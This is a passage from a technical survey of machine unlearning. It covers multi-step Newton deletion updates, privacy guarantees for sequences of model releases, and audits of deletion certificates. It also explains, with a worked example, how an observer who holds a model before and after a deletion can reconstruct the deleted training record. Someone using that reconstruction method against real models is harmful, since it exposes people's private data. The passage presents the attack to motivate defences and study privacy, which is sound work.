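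Guo and Cao propose taking several Newton steps, each limited to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable. The algorithm accepts a step only if the loss falls by a large enough share of the predicted amount, and otherwise tries a smaller region. Their bound on the distance to w_R shrinks by a constant factor per step, as it does for gradient descent.

They tested the method only on neural networks, whose loss is not convex. After biased deletions from a set of handwritten digits, their model scored 1.4 points below retraining on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 4 points for two methods based on a single Newton step. These results do not show that a single step fails for convex models. In the logistic regressions of Koh and colleagues, a single step usually remained accurate for coherent groups of up to a quarter of the training data, although the errors were larger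 for hospital readmissions.

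## What can be learned by comparing the model before and after a removal?

An observer who saves a model before and after a deletion has both w_S and w_R and can compute their difference. Each model may reveal little alone, but the difference depends on the deleted record in a known way. The formulas that predict the difference from the record can also be used to infer information about the record from the difference.

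### From the shift back to the record

For ridge regression, the earlier calculation for removing point i gave

(G − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(w_S − w_R) = eᵢxᵢ,

where the matrix on the left is the summed curvature of the retained data and eᵢ is the point's residual before the removal. Multiplying the shift by this matrix therefore gives a vector along the removed input. Multiplying by G instead gives the same direction, with the residual after the removal in place of eᵢ.

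If the model fits its intercept through a constant feature of 1, the last entry of xᵢ is 1, so dividing the product by its last entry recovers xᵢ in full. Suppose a model has one feature and an intercept, and the retained data have a curvature of 20 for the weight and 8 for the intercept, with no cross term. A deletion lowers the weight by 0.1 and the intercept by 0.05. Multiplying each decrease by its curvature gives (2, 0.4), and dividing by 0.4 gives (5, 1), so the deleted input was 5. The last entry of the product is the residual, so the label was 0.4 above the old model's prediction at 5.

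Even a small shift can reveal the removed record. If the residual were 0.004, the weights would move a hundredth as far, but the same steps would still return 5, provided the published weights have enough digits. A stability bound therefore offers no protection by itself. Without noise or rounding, the record stays hidden only if its residual is exactly zero, because refitting then changes nothing.

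The same method works for the logistic loss, but the observer has to approximate the average Hessian between the two solutions. Under the hinge loss, if no point changes group, the shift reveals only the part of the removed input that is perpendicular to the other margin points. If there are no other margin points, the shift reveals the direction of the whole input.

### How close do reconstructions come?

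Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion inference, reconstruction, and compliance in machine (un)learning*, warned that privacy attacks could become more damaging once models support deletion. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested this on simple models. Their observer has the parameter vectors from before and after the removal and a sample of public records from the same distribution as the training data, but no training records. It estimates the curvature from the public records and ignores the penalty. The second model is fully retrained, so the attack does not rely on incomplete deletion.

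The experiments used 2018 incomes from the American Community Survey in New York, California and Texas, and three image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They deleted each private record in turn and measured the cosine similarity between the record and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. For comparison, they also tested two other guesses, the average public record and the public record whose prediction changed most.

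For ridge regression on incomes, comparing the models before and after a removal gave nearly perfect reconstructions of the removed records in all three states, even though the models explained only about 30% of the variation in income. By contrast, a standard attack that uses a single ridge model to infer whether a given record was in the training data did little better than guessing.

Reconstructions were less exact for logistic regression and for support vector machines with a squared hinge loss, but many were still very similar to the deleted records. The squared hinge has curvature at every score below 1, so this does not test the ordinary hinge. Bertran and colleagues also attacked models trained on 4,096 random features of each input. They first recovered the deleted record's features, then searched for an input that would produce them. This attack produced recognisable images, but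 for support vector machines on the income data it did only about as well as choosing the public record whose prediction changed most.

An observer who ignores the penalty will distort the features that vary least. In the earlier ridge example, with features of mean square 1 and 0.0001 and λ = 0.0001, the observer would recover the first almost exactly and the second at half its true value. An observer who can guess λ can correct this. Later work extends reconstruction to neural networks, where *ReTrace* (2026) reports recovering up to 73.1% of deleted instances.

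### Why certified unlearning permits this

Bertran and colleagues attacked exact retraining, which satisfies the definition of certified unlearning perfectly. That definition places no condition on the earlier model, which the observer still has.

Stricter conditions on each release separately would not be enough. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that first publishes a random string of bits. When someone asks to delete a record, the algorithm publishes the string again with a bit flipped wherever the record has a 1. Each string alone is uniformly random, but together they reveal the record. A certificate that compares a whole sequence of releases with a sequence of retrained models has the same weakness.

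A more accurate update can make the attack easier. The method of Sekhari and colleagues adds no noise to the first model, and after a deletion it adds only enough to hide the error of the Newton step. With λ = 0.1, n = 10,000, 50 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Newton bound from earlier gives a noise vector of length about 0.000016. The deletion can shift the weights by up to 0.001, about 60 times as far, so the noise barely hides the difference between the two models.

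### Making every release private

The simplest defence is to publish one differentially private model and leave it unchanged. As Heinzler and colleagues point out, the observer then has no second model to compare it with, but the single release needs much more noise to cover later deletions.

An operator who wants to publish updated models can instead make the whole sequence of releases differentially private, which Bertran and colleagues note can rule out their attack. If the operator adds fresh Gaussian noise to each exact solution, protecting k releases together takes √k times as much noise in each, as with sequential deletions. In the earlier output-perturbation example with λ = 0.01, σ rises from 0.048 for one release to 0.068 for two and 0.48 for a hundred.

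For statistics that are sums over the data, the noise can grow much more slowly. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a known method that groups the T releases into nested blocks of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, with one noise vector per block. Each release includes the noise from at most log₂T + 1 blocks (11 for 1,024 releases), and the error grows like a power of log T.

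Kaplan and colleagues also require consistency, meaning that after a deletion, all later answers must have the same joint distribution as if the record had never been there. For sums, this requirement does not increase the order of the error, because the noise does not depend on the data. Ridge regression can use the method because its solution depends on the data only through the sums of xxᵀ and yx. Logistic regression and support vector machines have no such fixed set of sums.

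For other tasks, requiring consistency increases the error. To count the distinct items in a changing dataset, a private algorithm can track how often items have come and gone, and add little noise if there has been little change. A consistent algorithm cannot use the history that deletions have erased. Kaplan and colleagues prove that its error must be at least of order T^(1/4), even on sequences with no deletions, whereas privacy alone allows an error that grows like a power of log T.

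### Records that nobody asked to delete

A deletion can also expose someone else's record. Suppose five people contribute the values 1, 4, 9, 12 and 20, and the operator publishes the median, 9. If the person with 20 withdraws, the two middle values become 4 and 9. If the operator then publishes the lower one, that reveals the 4. If the operator publishes their average, 6.5, anyone who remembers the earlier median can calculate the 4.

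Support vector machines can behave the same way. In the earlier three-point machine, deleting the points at −1 and 0.5 leaves x = 2 as the only support vector, so an observer who knows this can recover that point's input as 1/w.

To address the objection that an exact median is not private even without deletions, Cohen and colleagues give a task that an algorithm can solve privately once, but for which retraining after a few deletions exposes almost every remaining record. The dataset contains ordinary records and marker records. The algorithm must approximately answer one batch of t questions from a fixed list of n counting questions about the ordinary records, and the number of markers determines which batch.

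If t is much smaller than n, a private algorithm can answer a batch of t questions with errors well below √n. An attacker who owns the markers deletes a few at a time, and after each deletion the retrained model answers the next batch. After n/t rounds the attacker has approximate answers to all n questions and can use a 2008 method by Dwork and Yekhanin to reconstruct nearly all the ordinary records. The attack works against any algorithm that stays accurate after every deletion.

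The number of markers can grow arbitrarily slowly with n, but only if the private algorithm has an unusually large δ. For a standard guarantee, the attacker must own more than about log(1/δ)/ε² points. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 1,400 points, ignoring constants, regardless of the dataset's size. The theorem shows that retraining does not guarantee privacy in general, but Cohen and colleagues designed the task for this proof, so it does not show that ridge regression or a support vector machine would leak nearly as much.

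Cohen and colleagues' alternative guarantee, undeleted-safe, protects the records that remain. It requires that someone who has only the first output and the values of the deleted records could simulate all later outputs, at least approximately. Later outputs therefore reveal nothing more about the remaining records. The guarantee does not limit what the first output reveals, and it does not protect the deleted records. Cohen and colleagues argue that people can weigh that risk before they ask for deletion. They also define versions for attackers who choose deletions after seeing earlier outputs.

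For example, an operator can add noise to a published sum once, then subtract each deleted value exactly. Retained records keep the differential privacy of the first release, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. Protecting the deleted values as well would require an error that grows at least logarithmically with that number. The same method works for ridge regression if the operator publishes noisy versions of its two sums and then subtracts each deleted record's terms.

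Similarly, the update of Sekhari and colleagues uses only the old weights, the stored Hessian and the deleted points, so its later outputs can reveal no more about the retained records than the old weights and the Hessian do. But the exact Hessian may itself reveal a great deal, which would count as additional leakage under Cohen and colleagues' definition. This argument does not cover retraining or *Descent-to-Delete*, because both read the retained data again at every deletion.

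### Auditing a deletion

A certificate depends on assumptions that may fail in practice, so testing a deletion method from outside is useful. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses the fact that two different deleted sets can leave the same retained set. If a method satisfies a pure guarantee at level ε, both results are within ε of the same retrained model and therefore within 2ε of each other.

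The auditor picks some batches of data at random, trains with them, deletes them, and then tries to tell from the final model which batches they were. If the auditor includes one of two candidate batches, the guarantee limits the chance of identifying it correctly to at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). An auditor who is right 95% of the time over many trials has evidence that ε is at least about 1.5. Failing to identify the batch proves little, because a better test might succeed. The auditor sees only the final model, so exact retraining would pass this audit despite the reconstructions described above.

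Most of the experiments used neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, continuing to train on the retained data gave a lower bound on ε of more than 80. The bound was 142.5 for a Newton-type update whose certificate holds only for convex losses. Adding ten times as much noise reduced this bound to 0.20 but also lowered test accuracy from 51% to 19%. Two methods with certificates for neural networks gave bounds too low to contradict their guarantees. For one of them, the bound stayed near zero even at a target ε of 100,000, so the test was too weak to check that certificate closely.

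Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited convex models, where they could compare the released weights directly with those from a run that deleted nothing. They chose the data to make the deletion as visible as possible.

| Certified ε | Audited ε, Newton step on a cubic loss | Audited ε, output perturbation on linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 10.2 |

The highest value the test could detect with 200,000 samples is 10.2. The audit gave a lower bound of zero for the Newton step on logistic regression.

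These differences follow from how close the actual shift comes to the bound used to set the noise. The two were close for output perturbation. For the cubic loss, the Newton step's error was at most 22% of its bound, and for logistic regression it was at most 0.003%, even after a search for the least favourable data. The noise in the logistic model was therefore tens of thousands of times larger than the error it was meant to mask.
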